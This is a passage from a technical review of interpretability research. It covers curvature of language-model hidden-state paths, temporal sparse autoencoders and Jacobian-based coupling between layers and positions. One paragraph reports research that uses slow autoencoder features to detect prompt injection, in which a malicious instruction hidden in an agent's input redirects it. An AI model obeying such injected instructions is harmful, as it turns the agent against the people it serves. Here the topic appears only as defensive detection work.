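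Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that language models benefit from straight paths in this way. They borrowed the idea from research on vision, which suggests that the brain turns the irregular sequence of images in a video into a straighter path that is easier to extrapolate. A model trained to predict the next word might learn to do the same with sentences. They measured straightening, the fall in curvature from the first layer to a later one. (Straightening therefore compares layers, but each curvature that goes into it comes from a single row.)

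Across 8,408 English sentences run through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average angle fell by roughly ten degrees between the first layer and the middle ones. For many sentences, it rose again towards the top. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change. Larger GPT-2 models straightened sentences more than smaller ones. A 12-layer model trained on a million words barely straightened sentences. Models trained on 10 million and 100 million words straightened them progressively more, but a billion words brought no further gain.

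Hosseini and Fedorenko also had GPT-2 XL complete sentences from their first three tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. From about layer 7 up, the model's continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones. This fits the hypothesis, but text generated this way also tends to be plainer and more repetitive than human text. In their example, the model continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a", repeating itself within seven tokens.

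### Straightening as the context grows

If straightening helps prediction, it should increase as a model learns from the prompt what to expect. Hosseini, Li and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026). On 600 narrative passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. It was weaker when they shuffled the tokens within each passage.

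They then constructed prompts whose structure Gemma could learn only from the context. They placed 36 common words at random on a 6 by 6 grid and generated random walks, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After a stretch of random walk, they inserted a five-word test walk that had not appeared before.

Hosseini and colleagues compared five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. With more context, Gemma gave higher scores to the current word's neighbours, and the path of the test walk became straighter in layers 15 to 25. Average straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap between the scores for neighbours and non-neighbours, and at 0.99 with the neighbours' scores alone. Any two quantities that both rise steadily with context will correlate strongly over five averages, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. A stricter test would be whether, at one context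 length, the model predicts straighter walks better than more crooked ones.

A harder version of the task makes it less likely that the model had only memorised pairs of words. Each place on a hidden 4 by 4 grid had four related words, and the model received one of them at random each time the walk reached that place. Hosseini and colleagues left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the context. When such a pair appeared in the test walk, Gemma still favoured the right words, and the path was still straighter than with a short context.

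They also report that three other measures of shape agree with the turning angle. One of these, Menger curvature, adds little because they compute it after rescaling every step to length one, which makes it equal to 2 sin(θ/2), a function of the same angle. The other two are more informative. With long contexts, the states of a test walk and the two words before it spread over fewer dimensions and lay closer to a single line.

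The link between straightening and prediction did not hold for prompts made up of worked examples, such as "Q: Latvia, A: Riga". Hosseini and colleagues measured separately how straight the question, the formatting between question and answer, and the answer were, using only prompts that Gemma completed correctly. In the country-and-capital task, the formatting became straighter with each example. The question became less straight after the first example, and the answer did not change significantly. In a set of riddles, the answer was significantly less straight after eight examples than with none.

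Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context, and that only some of these strategies straighten the path. This is plausible, but measuring an angle takes three positions. A one-word answer therefore yields few angles, and some of them must include the formatting around the answer. The results show most clearly that a path becomes straighter where the text follows a pattern the model has picked up, and are weaker evidence about how the model finds "Riga".

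### What angle to expect by chance

A turning angle of 110 degrees sounds like a sharp bend, but whether it is sharper than chance depends on the axis. Suppose the states at three successive positions vary independently around the same average, with a mean squared distance of s² from it. The two steps are x_2 − x_1 and x_3 − x_2. Both contain x_2, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average

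v_1 · v_2 = −s²

‖v_1‖² = ‖v_2‖² = 2s²

Even when the states are unrelated, the cosine between consecutive steps is about −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. If the state at position 2 is unusual, the path goes out to it and then comes back, so the two steps partly reverse each other.

Between layers, the steps are the layers' updates, which share no such term, so the angle expected by chance is 90 degrees, as for any two unrelated directions. Raw angles on the two axes therefore aren't directly comparable. An angle of 110 degrees means that a path along positions is straighter than chance, but that successive updates partly cancel along a path through layers.

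We can extend the calculation to states that have something in common. If ρ_1 is the correlation between neighbouring states and ρ_2 the correlation between states two positions apart, the cosine is roughly

−(1 − 2ρ_1 + ρ_2) / (2(1 − ρ_1))

| What the states along a row have in common | Expected turning angle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120° |
| A component that stays the same throughout, such as a fixed topic | 120° |
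| Context that fades, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours and 0.09 two positions apart | about 110° |
| Context that fades slowly, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.64 | about 96° |
| A steady direction of movement | close to 0° |

A fixed topic does not affect the angle because it cancels when we subtract one state from the next. Context that fades gradually lowers the angle, but never below 90 degrees.

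Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots for individual sentences show average angles of roughly 100 to 130 degrees in GPT-2 XL. At angles this large, continuing the last step in a straight line predicts the whole state less accurately than assuming that the state stays where it is. With steps of equal length, the squared error is about 2.7 times as large at 110 degrees, and extrapolation does better only below 60 degrees. The path may still be straight within a small part of the space that has little effect on the full angle, but the published averages don't establish this.

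Hosseini and Fedorenko themselves raise the rival explanation that predicting language rewards slowly changing context, which makes the path straighter as a side effect. The table shows that a modest amount of fading context would be enough to lower the angle from 120 to 110 degrees. To test this, they suggest training models on artificial texts that differ in how far back the useful context reaches. If straightening appeared even when only very recent words mattered, slowly changing context would be a poor explanation.

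*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that models extrapolate. At the layer it calls predictive, the direction of one step barely carried over to the next, so each word was "effectively a fresh computation". Yet words that pushed the state off its recent path were harder for human readers than their improbability would explain. The paper suggests that human writing has short-range continuity, which a model's states reflect even if the model doesn't use the path to make predictions.

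### Whether the angle affects the prediction

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether curvature at individual tokens is related to the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They measured curvature at each token by averaging the last three turning angles. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be higher where the turns were sharper, most clearly in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in entropy.

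They also changed the states directly, shifting the state at one position in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next position's state. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in entropy. Changes in curvature had no reliable relation to changes in entropy when the shifts were in random directions or along the directions in which states vary most overall. More curvature reliably went with more entropy only when the shifts followed the text's recent path, and the relation was strongest for shifts within the plane of the last two steps.

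This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. The higher layers compute the next token from the same state that King and colleagues shifted. Shifting it along the recent path changes the angle, but it may also remove or exaggerate what the latest word contributed. Either change could make the model less certain.

In a third experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8, which made the paths straighter. These models were slightly more confident than ordinary ones (their predictions had lower entropy), but their loss on unseen text was about the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models predict well because their paths are straighter, though the models were small and had seen only 100 million tokens.

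In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran stories through Qwen3-4B and measured the angles between successive tokens and the bending of each token's path through the layers. Both measures dropped at the last word of a sentence and recovered afterwards. The distance between neighbouring states was greatest at the start of the next sentence.

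He and colleagues suggest that the range of possible interpretations narrows as a sentence ends, which makes the computation more direct. Their regressions controlled for word position, the story and three measures of processing difficulty, and the sentence ending still made a clear difference to the paths. But sentence-final words may differ from other words in ways that these measures don't capture, and the study covers only one model.

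### How much carries over from earlier positions

Turning angles are unaffected by anything constant along a row, so they are a poor measure of how much of a state comes from its context. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured that share more directly in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The first measurement was of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which states vary. It equals one divided by the average squared cosine between states at the same position in different texts, taken over all pairs of texts. If the states were spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles to each other, the average would be 0.01 and the intrinsic dimension 100.

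The dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text. Some rise is expected because states at later positions can reflect more tokens. The measure also doesn't subtract the average state, so it would rise if a component common to all texts became weaker at later positions. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a fixed number of concepts could describe every position equally well.

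Hosseini and colleagues found that dimension fell with more context, but they measured how widely seven successive states spread within one text, whereas Lubana and colleagues compared different texts at one position. Both results can hold, because texts can become more different from one another as context builds up while each text's own path becomes more regular.

Lubana and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a state and the state a given number of positions earlier, for gaps of 5 to 20 tokens. In a stationary sequence, the similarity at any given gap would be about the same throughout the text. In both models it varied with position, so averaging each gap over the whole text would hide differences between the beginning and later parts.

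Finally, they tested how much of a state they could rebuild from earlier ones by finding the weighted sum of the states at preceding positions that came closest to it. With 500 preceding tokens, this captured up to 80 per cent of the variance. The calculation uses the present state to choose the weights, so the result doesn't show that earlier states can predict 80 per cent of the next one. Some of the match also comes from having 500 vectors to combine. States in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 components, so 500 random vectors would capture 500/2,304, or about 22 per cent, of an unrelated state's variance. The share would be higher if the vectors favoured the same directions as the state, as real hidden states tend to.

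### Why sparse autoencoders treat positions as independent

These findings matter for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool for breaking a language model's hidden states into parts that people can interpret. An SAE is a small network trained on those states. Its encoder turns the state x_t into a long list of numbers z_t, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies this list by a matrix D to rebuild the state. Each column of D is a direction in the space of hidden states, called a feature, and the corresponding number in z_t measures how active that feature is. In the France prompt, one feature might be active on names of countries and another on question marks.

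Training minimises the sum

Σ_t ( ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λR(z_t) )

The squared term measures the error of the rebuilt state, and R penalises lists with many or large entries. Each term in the sum involves only one position, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data after computing their hidden states would not change the sum.

Lubana and colleagues express this as an assumption about probabilities. Minimising the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable lists z_1, …, z_T, given the states and a prior belief of the form

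P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product of identical factors, one per position, so it treats positions as independent and equally sparse in expectation. Real hidden states fit neither assumption well. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if a state can vary in at least as many directions as the SAE can use active features to describe it, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some states that are very close to each other. A smooth change in the model's state could then look like a series of abrupt switches between SAE features.

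However, features can still be related across positions under an assumption of independence, because the encoder works on hidden states that already contain context and its output can reflect that context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested this with ordinary SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. After a feature had been active, later hidden states still pointed partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in documents assembled from sentences of different sources. Both kinds contain intact sentences, so the difference must come from continuity across sentences. Ordinary SAEs thus pick up some persistent information, but nothing in their training pushes them to represent it as persistent.

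### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each state into two parts:

x_t ≈ D z_(p,t) + D z_(n,t)

The predictable part, z_p, is a weighted combination of codes from earlier positions. An attention layer computes the weights, using the present state as its query. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder to give the novel part, z_n. At the second "capital" in the France prompt, we might expect the predictable part to reflect a question about geography and the novel part to reflect the word "capital".

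On Gemma-2-2B, the method rebuilt hidden states about as accurately as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up 74 to 80 per cent of the rebuilt state by length, but on its own it explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance. The novel part explained 64 to 66 per cent, so it contains most of what changes from one state to another. Lubana and colleagues see the predictable part's large share of length as in line with their earlier figure of 80 per cent, although that figure was a share of variance.

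One test of the method used 50 short stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events. Codes from standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case. In conversations, the predictable part traced a smooth path and separated the user's words from the assistant's.

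Some of this smoothness comes from the method. Moving the average of the last 50 codes forward one position drops one code and adds another, so the average would change slowly even if the codes themselves changed sharply. Temporal Feature Analysis uses selected weights instead of equal ones, but its output also tends to change slowly. The match with event boundaries is more interesting, because an average that ignored content would blur across them.

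Sentences such as "The old man the boat" are a harder test, because readers first take "man" as a noun when it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the predictable codes of the subject and the verb was about the same in both versions, whereas the similarity between their standard SAE codes varied a great deal. They conclude that the predictable part captures the correct reading. But the state at "man" cannot reflect "the boat", which comes later, so at that position the model can at best represent both readings as possible. A code that mostly summarises context might also change little because it is insensitive to single words.

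They obtained some causal evidence from a nine-word graph similar to the grid world. For four of the nine words, replacing a state's code with the code for another word on the graph changed the model's next prediction as the graph required. No other code they tried allowed such edits. The method worked best in the middle layers, and in layer 26 of Llama's 32 the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that is no longer needed for the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

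### Choosing or learning how long a feature lasts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a smaller change to the standard SAE. They reserve 20 per cent of the features for high-level information and add a term to the training objective for these features only. The term rewards the SAE when a token's high-level features resemble those of the previous token more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could satisfy the term by giving every token the same high-level features.

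Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features, using multiple-choice exam questions, to see what the features captured. Temporal SAEs were clearly better than standard SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and as good or slightly worse at identifying the token's part of speech. The high-level features, which made up 20 per cent of the total, mostly carried subject and context, while the rest carried more grammatical information. Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard SAEs.

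The results depend on which tokens the training objective compares. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from further back instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The features therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of timescale. This is reasonable for a tool that tracks topics, but we can't use the features to find out how long the model itself keeps information.

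Luo and colleagues let training set the timescale. In their Persistent SAE, each feature j has a state h_j that combines its own past with its new activation a_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

An activation's effect on the state halves after about seven tokens if λ_j is 0.9, and after about 69 if it is 0.99. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from h, so training raises λ_j only if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later hidden states.

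Most features were fast, and a small number were slow. The fast features tended to respond to particular words or parts of words. The slow ones were relatively often active at punctuation and conjunctions and seemed to track broad subjects. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. The classifier worked nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the subject labels. The method also adds only about 16,000 parameters, one per feature, while Luo and colleagues estimate that the attention part of Temporal Feature Analysis needs about a billion for the same number of features.

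They also tested whether slow features help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads. They ran records of agents' work through Gemma-2-2B and trained a classifier to detect an injection from the features at the end of the suspicious passage. When they applied the classifier up to 350 tokens later, it did better with slow features than with fast ones or standard SAEs, whose accuracy fell towards chance.

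However, a Persistent SAE carries its own state from one position to the next. If a feature was active at position 50, its state is still above zero at position 100, even if the language model's hidden state there contains no trace of it. A classifier that uses h at position 100 may therefore detect a feature that persists only in the SAE's state. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the signal could come from the decaying state as well as from renewed activity of the same feature. This distinction doesn't matter for detecting injections, but to learn what the model's hidden state contains at a position, we need to know whether the feature becomes active again there.

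Luo and colleagues ran a test that bypasses the SAE's memory. At a later position, they asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and shifted its hidden state along directions built from the slow features. This changed the balance between "yes" and "no" more consistently than shifts along directions built from the other features. Gemma therefore responds to these directions when it judges the text, but, as they note, this doesn't show that the original agent used the same information when it acted.

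### Why two positions may look alike

Suppose the states at "capital" in positions 4 and 9 of the France prompt are very similar at layer 20. The obvious reason is that both positions hold the same word, and both states can also reflect the earlier text "What is the". The first "capital" comes before "France", so anything in the state at position 9 that reflects France must be part of the difference between the two states.

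A similarity between the states at "France" (position 6) and "is" (position 10) is harder to interpret. Attention may have copied information about France to position 10. Both states may instead reflect the topic of geography, which each could have picked up separately from "capital" at position 4. They may also share a component present in nearly every state of the model, whatever the text. Comparing position 10 with the same position in a prompt about Peru would help separate these explanations, because the country would change while the topic and the general component stayed the same.

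Even if the information is specific to France, the model may not use it to make the prediction. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, including a biology question and an article about *Animal Farm*, and found that some features from one text stayed active in the next. The model had apparently kept information about a subject that was no longer relevant. This would appear as carry-over in a comparison of states, whether or not it affected any later prediction. Similar states also don't show that a layer transforms them in the same way, which self-coupling measures. To find out whether the prediction at position 10 depends on information shared with position 6, we would have to change that information and see whether "Paris" becomes less likely.

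## Comparing Jacobians across layers and across positions

How similar two hidden states are does not determine how similarly the next layer transforms them. To compare the transformations, Aubry and colleagues use Jacobians, matrices that show how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Each Jacobian describes one layer and one pair of positions, so the same method can compare layers at a fixed position or positions at fixed layers.

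### What a Jacobian records

The derivative of a function with one input and one output is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A Jacobian contains these rates for a function with several inputs and outputs, with one row per output and one column per input. For example, the Jacobian of f(a, b) = (ab, b²) at a = 1 and b = 2 has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 4). The first column, (2, 0), means that raising a by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged. At a = 1 and b = 0, that column is zero, so the same change in a has no effect.

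A Jacobian describes a function only near one point. For a transformer layer, that point is the set of states the prompt has produced so far. The layer's Jacobians therefore vary from prompt to prompt, even though its weights stay the same.

Aubry and colleagues define a block Jacobian for each layer l, source position s and target position t:

J^l(s→t) = ∂f_t^l / ∂x_s^(l−1)

Here f_t^l is the combined update that attention and the MLP in layer l add at position t. x_s^(l−1) is the state at position s just before that layer. In the France prompt, J^20(6→10) measures how a small change in the state at "France" before layer 20 would affect what layer 20 adds at the final "is".

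The causal mask makes the Jacobian zero whenever the source position comes after the target position. For a ten-token prompt, this leaves 55 Jacobians per layer that can be nonzero. Ten of them describe a position's effect on itself, and 45 link different positions. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 components per state has 1,760 such matrices, each with about 17 million entries. The total is around 30 billion numbers, several times the number of parameters in the model, so any practical comparison has to summarise them drastically.

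The definition covers only the update, not the skip connection, which carries the old state forward unchanged. With the skip connection, the derivative at a single position would be I + J^l(t→t), where I is the identity matrix. Because I is the same in every layer, it could make layers look alike even if their updates had nothing in common.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how much the main directions a layer responds to overlap with the main directions it writes to, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and about 0.016 is chance. With the skip connection included, the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. Without it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

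### Reading and writing directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into simple parts. Applied to a Jacobian J and a small change d in the source state, it gives

J d = s_1 (v_1 · d) u_1 + s_2 (v_2 · d) u_2 + …

The vectors v_1, v_2, … are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are u_1, u_2, …. Each term multiplies the change's component along v_i by the singular value s_i and produces a change of this size along u_i. We can therefore call the v's (right singular vectors) reading directions and the u's (left singular vectors) writing directions. By convention the largest singular value comes first, so the first few terms describe the changes to which the layer is most sensitive.

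Suppose v_1 pointed towards "the country is France", u_1 pointed towards "the capital is Paris", and s_1 were 3. Strengthening the country component slightly would then strengthen the capital component three times as much. Singular vectors need not have such a clear meaning, but some do. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the SVD to Jacobians from an input embedding to the output of the whole model, with the nonlinear parts frozen. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", it reports writing directions that decode to words about bridges and local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge. The words differed between input positions. A block Jacobian covers only one layer, and its writing directions may be harder to translate into words.

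### The coupling score

To compare two Jacobians, J and J′, Aubry and colleagues take the K leading reading and writing directions of J′ and examine what J does with them:

A = U′_K^T J V′_K

The columns of V′_K are the reading directions of J′, and the columns of U′_K are its writing directions. The first diagonal entry of A measures how much J moves the output along the first writing direction when the input moves along the first reading direction. The off-diagonal entries measure how much J moves the output along the writing direction of a different pair, for example along the second writing direction when the input moves along the first reading direction.

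If both Jacobians have the same leading singular vectors, A is diagonal and contains the K leading singular values of J. The coupling score measures the departure from this case:

c_K = 1 − ‖A − S_K‖ / (s_1 + … + s_K)

S_K is the diagonal matrix of those singular values, and the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For a two-dimensional example, let J have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and K is 2. If J′ has the same singular vectors, A equals S_K and the score is 1. If both bases of J′ are rotated by 45 degrees, A has the rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). All four entries of A − S_K then have size 0.5, so the norm is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

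| Singular vectors of J′, compared with those of J | Rows of A | c_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both bases rotated by 45 degrees | (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.67 |
| The same pairs in the opposite order | (1, 0), (0, 2) | 0.53 |
| The same reading directions, reversed writing directions | (−2, 0), (0, −1) | −0.49 |

In the third row, the two layers read and write along the same directions but rank them differently, which lowers the score. In the last row, one layer writes the exact opposite of the other, and the score is negative. The plots that Aubry and colleagues use to compare positions show only the absolute values of A, so they would look the same for this row as for the first.

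The score ignores the singular values of J′, so a Jacobian and a copy of it scaled by 1/100 score 1 against each other. The score can also depend on which Jacobian comes first. If the rotated Jacobian had singular values of 3 and 1, its score against J would be 1/2, but J's score against it would still be 2/3.

A score of 2/3 for bases 45 degrees apart may seem high, and unrelated Jacobians in a real model can score even higher. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64. The entries of A are then close to zero, and the score is about

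1 − √(s_1² + … + s_K²) / (s_1 + … + s_K)

With ten equal singular values (K = 10), the baseline is 0.68. With 410, about a tenth of the dimensions, it is 0.95. If one of the ten values is ten times as large as each of the others, the baseline for K = 10 falls to 0.45. Two models whose layers are equally well aligned can therefore have different scores because their singular values are spread differently. A fairer comparison would calculate the baseline for each Jacobian and report what fraction of the distance from that baseline to 1 the score covers.

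The matrix A itself doesn't have this problem. Unrelated directions are unlikely to produce a clear diagonal with small off-diagonal entries, whatever the singular values are, so plots of A are in some ways better evidence for coupling than the scores.

Another option is to compare only the spaces that the leading directions span. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this for the top 100 directions of Jacobians that run from a model's middle layer to its last layer, with a target one position after the source. It treats reading and writing directions separately and calculates the distance between two spaces from the angles between them. Reordering the directions doesn't change this distance, but neither does changing which reading direction is connected to which writing direction. In the two-dimensional example, the distance would be zero in all four cases, because two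 independent directions always span the whole plane.

### Four ways to pair Jacobians

Coupling can be measured between any two block Jacobians. Aubry and colleagues define depth-wise coupling, self-coupling and two forms of context-coupling by what the two Jacobians share.

| Comparison | The two Jacobians | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise coupling | J^l(t→t) and J^l′(t→t), with t fixed | At one position, do two layers respond in the same way to a change in that position's state? |
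| Self-coupling | J^l(t→t) and J^l′(t′→t′), with l and l′ fixed | Do two positions affect their own updates in the same way? |
| Context-coupling, source fixed | J^l(s→t) and J^l′(s→t′), with l and l′ fixed | Does one position affect different later positions in the same way? |
| Context-coupling, target fixed | J^l(s→t) and J^l′(s′→t), with l and l′ fixed | Do different earlier positions affect one position in the same way? |

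At the last position of the France prompt, depth-wise coupling might compare J^9(10→10) with J^16(10→10). High coupling would mean that both layers are most sensitive to the same changes in the state at "is" and turn them into updates in the same directions. Self-coupling might compare "France" with "is", using J^9(6→6) and J^16(10→10). Context-coupling could fix "France" as the source and compare its effects on the second "capital" and the final "is", or fix the final "is" as the target and compare the effects of "France" and "capital" on it.

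The last three comparisons allow l and l′ to be different layers. A low self-coupling between J^9(6→6) and J^16(10→10) could therefore come from the change of position or the change of layer. Comparing it with the depth-wise coupling between J^9(10→10) and J^16(10→10) would help distinguish these causes, because that pair involves the same two layers but only one position.

Using a single layer would avoid this problem, but the shared weights would then produce some alignment by themselves. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that attention in an untrained model is spread almost evenly over the earlier positions. The effects of positions 3 and 6 on position 10 in the same layer would therefore be nearly the same matrix, and their coupling would be close to 1 before any training. An untrained model is a more useful control when the comparison is between different layers,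 because their weights start out unrelated.

### The precedent in residual networks

The idea of comparing Jacobians across layers came from image recognition. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) studied residual networks (ResNets), whose layers, like those of transformers, add updates to a running state. These image classifiers have no token positions, so each layer has only one Jacobian, which can be compared only with those of other layers.

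In a ResNet trained to sort images into 100 classes, the matrix A, computed from the top 30 singular vectors of each layer's Jacobian, had a clear diagonal for almost every pair of layers. There was no alignment before training. The pattern appeared across several datasets, depths and widths in networks that generalised well, and the number of aligned directions increased with the number of classes.

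Li and Papyan also tested whether skip connections cause the alignment. They trained eight-layer networks with and without skip connections, and the alignment disappeared in those without. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although removing skip connections also makes training harder. Li and Papyan used eight layers because 16-layer networks failed to train without them. Randomly skipping layers during training, which forces the network to work without any particular one, made the alignment stronger.

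They also worked out what alignment would do to the path of a state. Suppose that every layer has just one important direction u, which it both reads and writes, and that layer i has a singular value of 1/i. If we treat the layers as exactly linear, each one multiplies the part of the state along u by 1 + 1/i. After k − 1 layers, that part has grown by a factor of

(1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2) … (1 + 1/(k−1)) = 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 · … · k/(k−1) = k

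The component along u therefore goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, while the rest of the state stays the same. The state moves in a straight line in equal steps, which is close to what Li and Papyan observed in trained networks.

In language models, however, Aubry and colleagues found that the largest singular values did not shrink with depth consistently across models. If they stay at a constant value σ, the component along u grows by a factor of (1 + σ) per layer. With σ = 0.1, it would be about 21 times as large after 32 layers. Coupling could therefore produce the exponential growth in the length of hidden states that Aubry and colleagues report.

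Besides a high coupling score, the derivation requires that reading and writing directions coincide and that the starting state lies along one of them. It also treats each update as the Jacobian times the present state, although a Jacobian describes only how the update would change if the state changed slightly. For example, a layer that added the same large vector to every state would have a Jacobian of zero. Finally, the derivation includes only each position's effect on itself and leaves out what attention brings in from other positions.

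### Coupling across depth

Li and Papyan left open whether transformers show similar alignment. Aubry and colleagues examined more than 30 language models, most with over a billion parameters, from at least eight organisations. For the France prompt, they followed the last position through layers 9 to 16 and compared each layer's Jacobian with every other's. In trained models, the matrices A had a visible diagonal and small values elsewhere. In untrained models, a diagonal appeared only where a layer was compared with itself, a case in which it is guaranteed by construction.

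They also followed coupling through the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, using copies of the models that the developers had saved and published at many points in training. With K = 10, the average score was low in the earliest copies and kept rising until the last, at step 143,000. In the 12-billion-parameter model, coupling also became strongest between neighbouring layers. This would be expected if each layer responds to slightly different things from the layer before it. It also fits the finding by Belrose and colleagues that a readout trained for one layer works fairly well on its neighbours.

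A change in the spread of the singular values would move the score's baseline, so it could explain part of the rise in the score. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the plots of A show the diagonal itself appearing with training. The size of the rise is harder to interpret without a baseline for each copy of the model. Jacobians also take a lot of computation, so Aubry and colleagues measured coupling on only a subset of their benchmark prompts and loaded some models with rounded weights.

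Average coupling hides differences between model families. Aubry and colleagues used school mathematics problems to measure how strongly each layer was coupled with all the others. In Llama models, coupling started low, rose in the middle layers, fell, and rose slightly at the end. In Gemma models, it started relatively high and declined steadily towards the last layer. In Phi models, it was much lower in the first layer than in the second, then declined slightly through the remaining layers.

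Aubry and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the same problems, a phrase that encourages a model to write out its reasoning. The shape of each profile hardly changed. Coupling was higher with the phrase in Llama models and lower in Phi-2, while in Gemma it rose in some layers and fell in others. The profile seems to depend more on the model than on how the question is put, at least for this one change of wording. Depth-wise coupling may therefore reveal more about the organisation of a trained network than about its response to a particular prompt. (Models with higher average coupling also did better on benchmarks, but that does not show that their layers cooperate more.)

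### Coupling across positions

Self-coupling was strong in trained models. For two randomly chosen layers, the matrices comparing how each of two positions affects itself had clear diagonals for many pairs of positions. Untrained models generally lacked this pattern. The trained layers therefore seem to share some of their main directions across positions, even when the tokens are as different as a country's name and a question mark.

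Context-coupling also appeared with training, but it was less regular. With either the source or the target fixed, some pairs had a clear diagonal and others did not. For depth-wise coupling there are also average scores, but the evidence for self-coupling and context-coupling consists mainly of plots for individual prompts and layer pairs. That evidence is enough to establish that both exist, but not how common or strong they are across ordinary text.

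The two kinds of Jacobian have different ingredients, which may explain part of the contrast. Let H(s→t) be the Jacobian of the attention update alone, and M_t the Jacobian of the MLP at the target position. The MLP works on the state after attention has changed it, so the chain rule gives

J(t→t) = M_t + H(t→t) + M_t H(t→t)

J(s→t) = H(s→t) + M_t H(s→t), if s comes before t

M_t appears on its own only in the first line, because an MLP has no direct effect between positions. In the second line, the MLP only transforms what attention has brought from the source position. A position's effect on itself therefore always includes a direct contribution from the MLP, which uses the same weights at every position. If the MLP parts of two layers are aligned, self-coupling can be high even when attention behaves quite differently at the two positions.

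### What self-coupling leaves out

The Jacobians used for self-coupling completely describe one thing, which is how a small change at a position affects later states at that same position. Because of the causal mask, a change at position 10 before layer 15 can reach position 10 after layer 16 only by staying there, and its effect is exactly

(I + J^16(10→10)) (I + J^15(10→10))

A change at "France" has more routes to the same place. It can move to position 10 in layer 15 or in layer 16, or it can stop at position 7, 8 or 9 in between. Its effect is the sum of five terms:

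J^16(6→10) (I + J^15(6→6)) + (I + J^16(10→10)) J^15(6→10) + J^16(7→10) J^15(6→7) + J^16(8→10) J^15(6→8) + J^16(9→10) J^15(6→9)

Every term contains at least one Jacobian that links different positions, and the last three terms contain only Jacobians of this kind. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* uses the same kind of sum over paths to bound how much an earlier position can affect a prediction. With all 32 layers, there are 52,360 paths from position 6 to position 10. Self-coupling and depth-wise coupling compare only the parts of these paths that stay at one position. Both could therefore be perfect in a model that could not answer the question because it never moved information from "France" to "is".

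The self-coupling Jacobian J(10→10) depends on the states at positions 1 to 9, even though its source and target are both position 10. Changing the state at position 10 changes its query, which can shift attention from "France" to "capital", for example. The effect on the update depends on what the head copies from each of those tokens, which in turn depends on the states at their positions.

Fernando and Guitchounts remove this dependence by passing the last position's state through each layer alone. Attention then has only one position to draw on, and its weight is always 1. Their matrices describe a layer's response to a state taken out of its prompt, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their results with those of Aubry and colleagues. (They found that the main writing directions of one layer matched the main reading directions of the next only about as well as chance.)

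### Why context-coupling is hard to summarise

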